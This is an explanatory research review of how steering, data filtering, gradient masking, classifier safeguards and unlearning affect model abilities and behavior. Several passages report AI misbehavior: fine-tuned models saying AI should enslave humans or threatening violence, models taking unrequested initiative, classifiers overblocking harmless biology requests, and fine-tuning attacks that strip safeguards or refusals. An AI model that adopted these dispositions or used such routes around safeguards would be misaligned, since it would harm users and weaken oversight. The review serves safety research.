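For each model and behavior, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the most effect on multiple-choice answers. At that layer, Raj tried values of α from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Three tests served as the protected abilities: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). A strength was acceptable only if

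lower confidence bound of the accuracy change ≥ −budget

on all three tests. The lower bound is a pessimistic estimate that allows for chance variation. From the acceptable strengths, Raj took the one that changed the behavior most. Zero was always an option, so the procedure could select no steering at all.

Raj then froze each setting and tested it on new questions. To pass, a setting had to change the behavior in the intended direction by more than chance would explain and again stay within the budget on all three tests.

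| Budget | Cases with no steering | Nonzero settings | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 of 56 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 1 of 56 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 0 of 56 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The 1-point budget produced a usable setting in only 9 of 56 cases, counting cases with no steering in the total. At that budget, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings still changed the behavior on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the budget. Across all the settings, steering shifted the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

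The low pass rate at 1 point partly reflects the size of the tests, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose that on a 1,500-question test, steering makes a model miss 30 questions it used to get right and get right 30 it used to miss. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but the lower confidence bound on the change is about one point below zero, so the setting is borderline. The selection procedure also favors settings that were lucky the first time, and some of those will do worse on new questions. A failure at the 1-point budget therefore doesn't prove that the model lost a full point of accuracy.

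The models ranked differently at different budgets. With a 1-point budget, Mistral passed in four of its five nonzero cases and Llama 2 in none of its three. With a 3-point budget, Mistral had the lowest pass rate, 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 the highest, 12 of 14.

### Losses that the protected tests missed

Raj next evaluated the models steered under the 3-point budget on two tests not used to choose the settings. Accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems, fell by 10.24 percentage points on average. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose by 6.63%, and it tended to rise more at higher relative strengths.

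The math result is imprecise because Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions. The average drop amounts to six or seven extra wrong answers per setting, and only 14 of the 56 individual drops were clearly larger than chance would explain. The average is better supported than any single result, but Raj tested every setting on the same 64 questions, which may have been unusually sensitive to steering.

A larger loss on GSM8K would make sense, though, because steering affects every token of the model's written reasoning, while the model only chooses between fixed answers on the protected tests.

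The effect on behavior was also less reliable when the models wrote their own answers. Raj gave them 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors, and another language model scored from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer showed the behavior.

| Behavior | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

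Only sycophancy increased when the models were steered toward it and decreased when they were steered against it. Steering against hallucination led the models to make up slightly more than before, although Raj didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings.

These averages also leave out the worst failures. Llama 3.1 kept writing until it hit a limit of 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusing, and on 5 of 24 when Raj steered it toward hallucination. Raj excluded those prompts before scoring because they had no finished answer to compare. The multiple-choice tests used to select the settings could not have revealed this problem.

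### When coherence fails first

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between a model's exam scores and the quality of its writing. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward and away from six personas, such as evil, sycophantic and humorous. A separate model scored the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100.

MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of their original values for every persona except the hallucinating one, even when the steering was strong enough to make the model's writing incoherent. MMLU probably stayed stable because each answer is a single choice, which gives errors little room to build up. Izawa and colleagues also used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit. Those scores declined modestly, but only after coherence had started to collapse.

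Perplexity was no better as a warning sign, since it showed no clear relationship with coherence. *Angular Steering* (2025), which introduces a method that rotates activations, reports that perplexity fell below its normal level as steering moved models toward harmful answers. This happened because the models still assigned those answers a higher probability than the refusals they had learned later. An evaluator who relied on perplexity could therefore mistake a loss of safety for an improvement in fluency.

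Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed sooner when they strengthened a persona than when they suppressed one. This is encouraging for safety work, which usually aims to suppress personas, but suppressing a persona too strongly also made the model's writing less coherent.

They suspected that the damage came from adding the vector to the residual stream, as researchers usually do. Every layer adds its output to this running total, so changing it disturbs many kinds of information at once. In each model, they found three attention heads (small components that draw on earlier tokens) that contributed most to all six personas. Switching off these heads in Qwen2.5-7B sharply weakened the personas but left coherence and MMLU scores stable.

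The researchers then steered only those heads. To compare methods, they calculated the average persona score each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, steering the heads scored 60.7, against 17.8 for steering the residual stream at the usual place. Steering the heads was the best of five options in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen2.5-7B and in 9 of 12 on Llama-3.1-8B. But when the researchers strengthened harmful personas, steering the residual stream sometimes did less damage to other abilities, as measured by MMLU and IFEval.

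### Choosing the least damaging push

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat the problem as one of geometry. A model represents many features as directions in its activations, and a push toward one feature usually shifts others. They define collateral damage as the average squared shift along the other features:

damage = average of (f · (x′ − x))² = (x′ − x)ᵀ Σ (x′ − x)

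where f is the direction of another feature and Σ describes how costly it is to move in each direction. In practice, they estimate Σ from the model's activations on reference text, so moving along a direction that the model uses heavily costs more. Their method, COAST, considers only activations of the original length that point far enough toward the target, and looks for the one that does the least damage.

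On Qwen2.5-14B, performance fell as this measure of damage rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on each of six short tests. Across four models with 3 to 14 billion weights, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain vector addition when both steered equally well.

Most of that advantage may come from keeping the activation's length fixed. A simpler method, Slerp, which rotates the activation toward the target without changing its length, did almost as well. Averaged over all strengths, the two methods' accuracy differed by at most 0.33 percentage points on any model. The experiments steered models toward complying with harmful requests, so they don't show directly how well COAST would preserve abilities while removing a bad behavior.

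### Steering larger models

Some of the best evidence on larger models comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They told Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or to treat distressed users dismissively, then tried to restore honesty and compassion by steering.

Uniform steering adds the same vector at every token. The researchers compared it with two methods that act only when needed. Both measure how far an activation x extends along the desired direction v, here with length 1. If this value, ρ = x · v, is below a boundary m that separates good answers from bad ones, the methods make these changes:

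Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP): x′ = x + (s − ρ)v

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP): x′ = x + 2α(m − ρ)v

StTP and StMP change only activations below the boundary. StTP moves them all to the same target value s. StMP moves each one in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so an activation just below it hardly changes. With α = 1, StMP reflects the activation across the boundary.

For each method, the researchers chose the setting that restored the most honesty or compassion while keeping at least 90% of the normal coherence score. The results for Llama-3.3-70B follow.

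| Method | Honesty score | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Uniform steering | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

The model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion with good instructions and no steering. StMP restored most of the compassion while barely lowering the model's MMLU score. It also did the least damage when steering for honesty, but it restored less of the behavior, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering.

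Steering one model toward honesty with StTP lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. Herbster and colleagues traced the drop to ordinary text, such as exam questions, which often fell below the model's honesty boundary, so StTP pushed activations that needed no correction. On Qwen3.6-27B, StTP restored honesty without this loss.

In the honesty tests on Llama-3.3-70B, the model steered with StTP had a sharply lower MMLU score, but its answers still scored 87 for coherence, compared with 95 for the well-behaved model. Izawa and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which fluency fell while the exam score held. Coherence scores and exam scores therefore can't substitute for each other.

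Uniform steering toward compassion also made Llama-3.3-70B's answers less coherent and more repetitive over ten-turn conversations with a distressed user. The share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%, but it stayed stable under StMP. Stronger uniform steering toward compassion lowered the model's MMLU accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

Lost ability can also look like better behavior. Herbster and colleagues had copies of Llama-3.3-70B play *Among Us*, a game in which impostors lie to the other players, called crewmates. When they steered the impostors toward honesty, the crewmates won 95% of games with StTP and 80% with StMP, up from 49%. They attribute these gains to honesty because, they write, neither method measurably reduced capability. But StTP had lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some impostors may have lost because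 they played worse. StMP's result is better evidence that honesty made the difference, because StMP lowered the score by only about 3 points.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports less damage with a method called activation capping, tested on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first found a direction v that separates a model's usual assistant character from other roles it can play. They then kept activations from falling too far from the assistant end:

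x′ = x − v × min(x · v − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest value allowed. An activation already above τ doesn't change, and one below it moves up only as far as τ. The researchers set τ near the average value for normal assistant answers and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, grade-school math and emotional intelligence. This suggests that a large change in behavior doesn't always require a large loss of ability. However, the researchers chose the best settings using the same tests they reported results on. Raj's settings often did worse on new questions, so capping may harm abilities somewhat more than reported.

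Direct comparisons of small and large models give mixed results. In *Angular Steering*, models with 7 to 14 billion weights stayed coherent however far the method rotated their activations, while models with 3 billion often did not. Hao and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B also stayed coherent at higher strengths than the 8B version, and steering kept increasing the target behavior until α reached about 6. Yet with α = 2 and vectors made from 89 pairs, the 70B model's MMLU score fell by 8.4%, while the 8B model's rose by 3.7%. The same α may have steered one model more strongly than the other, so this comparison doesn't show whether larger models retain more of their knowledge when steered.

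### Is steering worth the damage?

Developers can often change a model's behavior just by adding instructions to its prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Each method had to make the model express a chosen concept in its answers. The researchers combined 11 measures of side effects into one score, which covered qualities such as fluency, knowledge, math and safety.

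On both models, every steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage overall. Stronger steering generally caused larger side effects, although weak steering sometimes improved other scores slightly. For the same effect, methods that trained their vectors usually did less damage than methods that only averaged activations.

Steering also worked less well in unfamiliar conditions. On the 2-billion-weight model, Yang and colleagues took vectors made from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table compares DiffMean, which adds an average difference in activations much as Raj's method does, with a prompt written by another language model. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 2.

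| Method | Gain in target concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

DiffMean had a third of the effect and did much more damage, especially outside English. A developer who tested it only on English prompts would have badly underestimated the damage.

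These experiments added a concept to a model's answers, and prompting may make that easier than removing an unwanted behavior. Prompting is also a weaker option when someone else controls the instructions. In Herbster and colleagues' experiments, the prompt told the model to lie, and steering still restored much of its honesty.

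## Can a dangerous capability be withheld without weakening the rest of the model?

Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model with little measured loss elsewhere, at least in models much smaller than today's leading ones. The clearest results come from models trained without the dangerous material, which resemble Model B and its fluent but ignorant answer about viruses. Whether such a model has accidentally lost anything depends partly on how its developer separates dangerous knowledge from closely related useful knowledge.

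### Intended and collateral loss

If a developer wants a model to know nothing about making viruses more lethal, a low score on that topic is intended, but a lower score in history would be an unwanted side effect. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) sorted their test questions this way in *Deep Ignorance*, when they removed hazardous biology from a model's training data. Their target was the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They treated MMLU's high-school and college biology questions as related knowledge worth keeping, and its 53 subjects outside biology as unrelated knowledge.

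They left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of both groups because these overlap too much with the target. A model could therefore lose all its knowledge of virology without a drop in either measure of retained knowledge. Excluding the questions makes sense if virology is the target, but a vaccine researcher would consider the loss collateral damage.

The overlap between dangerous and beneficial knowledge is hard to avoid. One WMDP question is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Viral vectors are viruses altered to carry genes, and gene therapists use them to treat patients. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two more examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of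 a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. In both cases the dangerous step is part of the beneficial work, so any boundary will either leave some dangerous knowledge in the model or remove some that medicine needs.

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's questions to define what to remove, and they acknowledge that they did not try to settle where the boundary should be.

### How data filtering works

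Their filter had to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions, so it began with a fast search and used a slower check only where necessary.

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.
2. Software searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed.
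3. In the strictest version, the software deleted all the others. In a milder version, it passed them to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. The classifier estimated the probability that each document was hazardous, and the software deleted those above a threshold of about 1%.
4. The researchers trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text. They repeated a little of it so that every model read the same total, 550 billion tokens.

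Even with the classifier, the whole procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The word list flagged a lot of harmless text. It included "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly" (a birth defect), and the strictest version deleted any document containing at least two such terms. On a test set with many difficult cases, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

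The share of harmless documents was probably higher in the real training data. The list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, but the filter removed only 0.94% when it used the classifier with a 50% threshold. If the classifier was roughly right, about nine in ten documents the list removed were probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much in order to miss as little hazardous text as possible.

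### What the filtered models lost

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights. Training had a main stage and a shorter final stage with more high-quality and specialized text. The table compares an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. For both filtered models, the researchers used the word list alone to filter the main-stage text, but for the second they added the classifier in the final stage.

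| Test | No filter | Word list in both stages | Word list, then classifier in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
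| Average of the four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The second biology test presented each answer option to the model separately. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer and took the most probable one as its choice. Both filtered models scored close to the guessing rate of 25%.

The models did better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the options give clues. On the full WMDP biology test, someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers had dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

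The strictest filter lowered the general average by half a point and MMLU by 1.7 points, although O'Brien and colleagues report no observed degradation in their abstract. MMLU's biology questions may account for part of its drop. The milder filter raised the average by 1.8 points, but nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA. Across the four filtered models they compared, LAMBADA scores ranged from 47% to 54%, with no obvious relation to how much text the filter removed. Chance differences between training runs could easily be larger than a half-point loss.

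These results are good evidence that filtering need not do broad damage, but much weaker evidence about its effect on advanced reasoning. Even the unfiltered model was weak, scoring 45% on MMLU. That exam includes some multiple-choice mathematics and computer science, but none of the four general tests requires a model to write out a solution, a program or an essay. None of the models had received the training that turns a base model into an assistant. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect.

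Filtering was much more durable than the safeguards added after training. One of these, Circuit Breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it but did not change the filtered models' hazardous-biology scores. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as the other safeguards withstood. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, whereas unlearning often leaves it recoverable.

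Filtering seems less suited to changing a model's dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They hypothesize that this is because precise scientific facts come from few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. Filtering can also make a bad behavior harder to control later, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, because a model that has seen few examples of the behavior may represent it poorly.

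### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A filter doesn't protect against the documents it misses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a method called selective gradient masking, which trains the model on all the data but confines the unwanted knowledge to a small set of weights that the developer deletes after training.

In their main experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other processing units in each layer for biology. Training then treated three kinds of text differently:

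- **Text labeled as biology.** The algorithm computes the usual weight changes but sets them to zero everywhere outside the reserved part, so only that part learns from the text.
- **Text labeled as something else.** The algorithm switches off the reserved part while the model reads, so the model learns to manage without it.
- **Unlabeled text.** The whole model reads and learns as usual.

At the end, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

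The method can handle unlabeled biology text because the reserved part of the model comes to specialize in biology. Once that part holds most of the model's biology knowledge, training on a new biology passage mostly changes the weights there, even if the passage has no label.

Shilov and colleagues measured how well this works by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleting the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it. They define leakage as the ratio of these two numbers:

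leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A data filter that missed the same text would have 100% leakage by definition, because the model would learn from all of it. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

The method made the model somewhat worse at English. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, the masked model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

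In the biology experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They measured knowledge by loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and a higher loss on biology articles means more forgetting.

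Masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It also preserved more knowledge of neighboring sciences than the strict filter, but less than the weak one. On culture, geography and history, the masked model did slightly worse than the unfiltered model, as if it had been trained with 5% or 6% less computation. Both filtered models did better than the unfiltered model on these subjects, because the same amount of training covered less biology and more of everything else.

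Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking offers the better trade-off, because at any given level of general knowledge the masked model had less biology knowledge. A developer who cared most about general knowledge at the end of training might still choose a filter.

The weak filter also shows that some loss of knowledge in related subjects may be unavoidable. It removed only biology articles, yet the model became worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, as Shilov and colleagues had expected. Better labels would not prevent this decline if understanding medicine depends on knowing biology.

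They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it knew as much biology as a model trained on everything.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking's small advantage over the weak filter may not mean that it removed the capability more deeply, because the masked model was slightly worse in general when retraining began. When Shilov and colleagues retrained an earlier version of the filtered model whose general performance matched the masked model's, the two progressed similarly in the later stages of retraining.

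These models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so loss is the only measure of what they forgot. *Gradient Routing* (2024) applied an earlier form of the method to hazardous biology, in a model with 700 million weights. The researchers confined whatever the model learned from 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to a set of units and then deleted those units. Even after retraining on virology text, the model's loss was 0.182 higher on hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on general educational text.

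Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 0.18, which is the collateral damage ratio that Su and colleagues used for unlearning. Their averages for gradient ascent gave about 0.54 on unrelated text. The comparison is rough because the models and texts were different, but it suggests that planning for deletion before training can reduce the damage. Such planning doesn't solve the dual-use problem, as the word "vaccine" on the list shows.

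Masking also produces two models from one training run. A developer could give the complete version to trusted medical researchers and release the other to everyone else.

### Restricting access to the ability

Anthropic already offers two versions of a model without deleting capabilities from either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

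The biology safeguards rely on classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check for risky requests and harmful outputs. When a classifier detects a risky biology request, the system normally sends it to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, for an answer. Rerouting the request this way leaves Fable's weights unchanged.

This arrangement should leave Fable's other abilities alone, and the published scores are consistent with that. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores of 74.6% for Fable with its safeguards on and 75.3% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. It doesn't explain the difference, which may be due to chance. The page gives a protein design score for Mythos 5.2 (85.1%) but not for Fable 5.2.

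Using a classifier to block dangerous requests also blocks some people with harmless questions. Anthropic deliberately launched an earlier version, Fable 5, with almost all biology requests blocked. It estimated that narrowing the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The classifier also had a safety margin, so it blocked some requests that were very likely harmless but close to risky ones.

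Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, and most sessions probably have nothing to do with biology, so it could be low even though the model was close to useless to biologists in their own field.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a new classifier had cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The company had rewritten the rules that define a risky request to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on them. Fable now answered questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork far more often. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development because virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Fable 5.2 still sends many biology and cybersecurity requests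 to Opus models.

Anthropic corrected much of this overblocking in several weeks without having to change the main model. A developer who had filtered too much biology out of the training data would have to retrain the model. But a model guarded by a classifier still has the dangerous ability. An attacker may trick the classifier, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without it. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider controlling the training data the most robust defense for models whose weights are public.

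### Rebuilding the missing knowledge

A capable model may not need the documents its developer removed. It may be able to work out the missing knowledge from the chemistry, biology and general reasoning that remain, or a user may supply it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the second possibility with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but an attacker who also fine-tuned the model could overcome every defense the team tried. Circuit Breaking may also block legitimate work, since a vaccine researcher might want help with the same abstract.

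Withholding dangerous knowledge from a model may not help if the model can find it with a search tool. A partial answer is that a person could find the same document, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a model that only looks up facts, but less so for one that can combine many documents or guide a beginner through the work. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't get anywhere else.

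O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dual-use knowledge, then let it consult a restricted database when it is working for a trusted user. A vaccine researcher, for example, would get the information without the company storing it in the model's weights.

Their experiments provide little evidence about whether a model could deduce the missing knowledge unaided, because a model with 6.9 billion weights and modest test scores can't reason nearly as well as a leading one. If a stronger model could deduce it, withholding the dangerous capability would damage general competence, because the developer would have to remove some of the underlying science or weaken the model's reasoning.

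Siddiqui and colleagues reply that making attacks harder is still worthwhile, and O'Brien and colleagues give some idea of how hard they are. An attacker who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can probably run thousands more, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. Good training data is harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. However, nobody knows how much such data an attacker would need, and if one group built and shared a dataset, the next could use it at almost no cost.

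Siddiqui and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the model's weights for knowledge that the model rebuilds by reasoning. A classifier that checks the finished answer can block a dangerous explanation whether the model memorized it, deduced it or read it in the prompt.

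## Can these interventions create new bad behavior or a less coherent character?

Steering, unlearning and fine-tuning can all create new bad behavior, often while a model's exam scores stay about the same. This complicates the common argument that a model needs some competence to behave well, and that damaging that competence can therefore defeat the purpose of an intervention.

A model could become worse behaved if it makes mistakes that harm users, if behaviors the developer wasn't targeting change, or if its overall character changes. Lost competence directly explains only the harmful mistakes. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the other two, and the models in those experiments usually kept their measured abilities.

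### When mistakes harm users

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe or unhelpful AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or too little wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. On this view, a model with good values can still be dangerous because it knows too little.

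Suppose a medical chatbot answers 10,000 questions a week, and 20 of its answers help someone misuse a drug. An intervention stops all 20 but raises the share of wrong answers to ordinary questions from 1% to 2%, which adds about 100 mistakes. If one in five of those mistakes injures a patient, the intervention causes about 20 injuries, as many as the misuse it prevented could have caused.

Nobody can fill in these figures for a real model yet, because researchers testing unlearning and steering usually count wrong answers rather than measure the harm they cause. Many of the bad answers that Ko and colleagues found after unlearning were gibberish or incomplete, and few people would act on gibberish, but a fluent wrong answer is harder to notice. Some unlearning methods are designed to keep a model fluent on the erased topic, so if the erasure spreads to a neighboring topic such as vaccine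 side effects, a patient may get confident misinformation with no sign that anything is wrong.

### How steering one behavior changes others

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering toward one behavior affects others. They studied 67 behaviors, including conciseness, empathy and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behavior they could reliably steer, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, all weak enough to keep the text from degenerating. Another model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect of steering A on behavior B is

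side effect = (change in B's score per unit of steering toward A) × (range of strengths)

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed an effect that chance would not explain. The median effect among these was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Some effects were much larger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward more secure code raised its score for initiative by 0.92 points, so a developer who wanted safer code might also get a model that does things nobody asked for.

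Steering one behavior often affected a second behavior differently from how steering the second affected the first. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behavior affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs.

This is a problem for developers who try to predict side effects from the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict when A's effect on B will differ from B's effect on A. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict its effect on refusals, so a developer can't assume a vector is safe because that similarity is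 low.

The researchers did better by estimating how steering at one layer would affect later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. For the side effects they predicted to be largest, they got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. These predictions could help a developer decide what to test, but they are wrong too often to replace testing.

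Most of these side effects are not misbehavior. About 64% of the variation came from a single pattern of answers becoming more elaborate or more terse. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When one human rater checked 15 of the behaviors, their rankings of the answers matched the judge's closely enough to meet the researchers' standard on only four.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can cause much larger changes in behavior. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before training. Some answers praised Nazi ideology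 or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow task to broad misbehavior.

Lost competence is a poor explanation for the misbehavior. Betley and colleagues excluded incoherent answers, and the misbehavior was more common in stronger models, reaching about 50% in GPT-4.1. The models also still usually refused openly harmful requests.

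The apparent intent behind the code seems to matter more. A model trained on examples where users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, showed no similar misbehavior in the original tests. One hypothesis is that training a model to sabotage code without telling the user strengthens internal features associated with a malicious character, and that these features also contribute to harmful answers on other subjects.

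*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, was given a sentence to complete about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described confronting the person with a gun.

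Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misbehavior usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that produced it, stopping early would have avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model learned about the coding task. Betley and colleagues, working with a different model, had concluded that early stopping was unlikely to be a simple fix. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also tested earlier work suggesting that a little good training could quickly reverse it, and found that most of the apparent recovery disappeared when they controlled for answer length.

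These experiments taught models something bad, whereas developers use unlearning to remove something. A closer test would remove one behavior and check whether the model's other behaviors got worse.

### Unlearning refusals in one area

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, although the behavior they removed was refusal in one area. The developer of a security tool might want a model that discusses cyberattacks but still refuses other dangerous requests. The researchers collected a model's own refusals in the chosen area and used negative preference optimization to make those refusals less likely. The table gives the share of prompts that Mistral-7B refused.

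| Type of prompt | Before unlearning | After unlearning cybersecurity refusals | After unlearning safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals mostly affected cybersecurity and general safety prompts. Unlearning safety refusals had much wider effects, and Mistral-7B stopped refusing most cybersecurity prompts, which were not the target. This pattern matched the model's internal representations before unlearning, where safety overlapped with every other area and cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety.

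The model's MMLU score fell by only 0.3 points after the cybersecurity unlearning and 1.1 points after the safety unlearning. This was partly by design, because Mushtaq and colleagues chose versions of the model whose scores on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. That limit on capability loss did not preserve the model's refusals.

The researchers then repeated the unlearning with a retain set, made up of refusals from the other areas and some harmless examples, which reduced the loss of refusals in those areas. In Qwen-7B, unlearning safety refusals had cut cybersecurity refusals from 93% to 13% without a retain set, but only to 55% with one. In Mistral-7B, the retain set fully restored cybersecurity refusals but raised bias refusals only to 56.5%.

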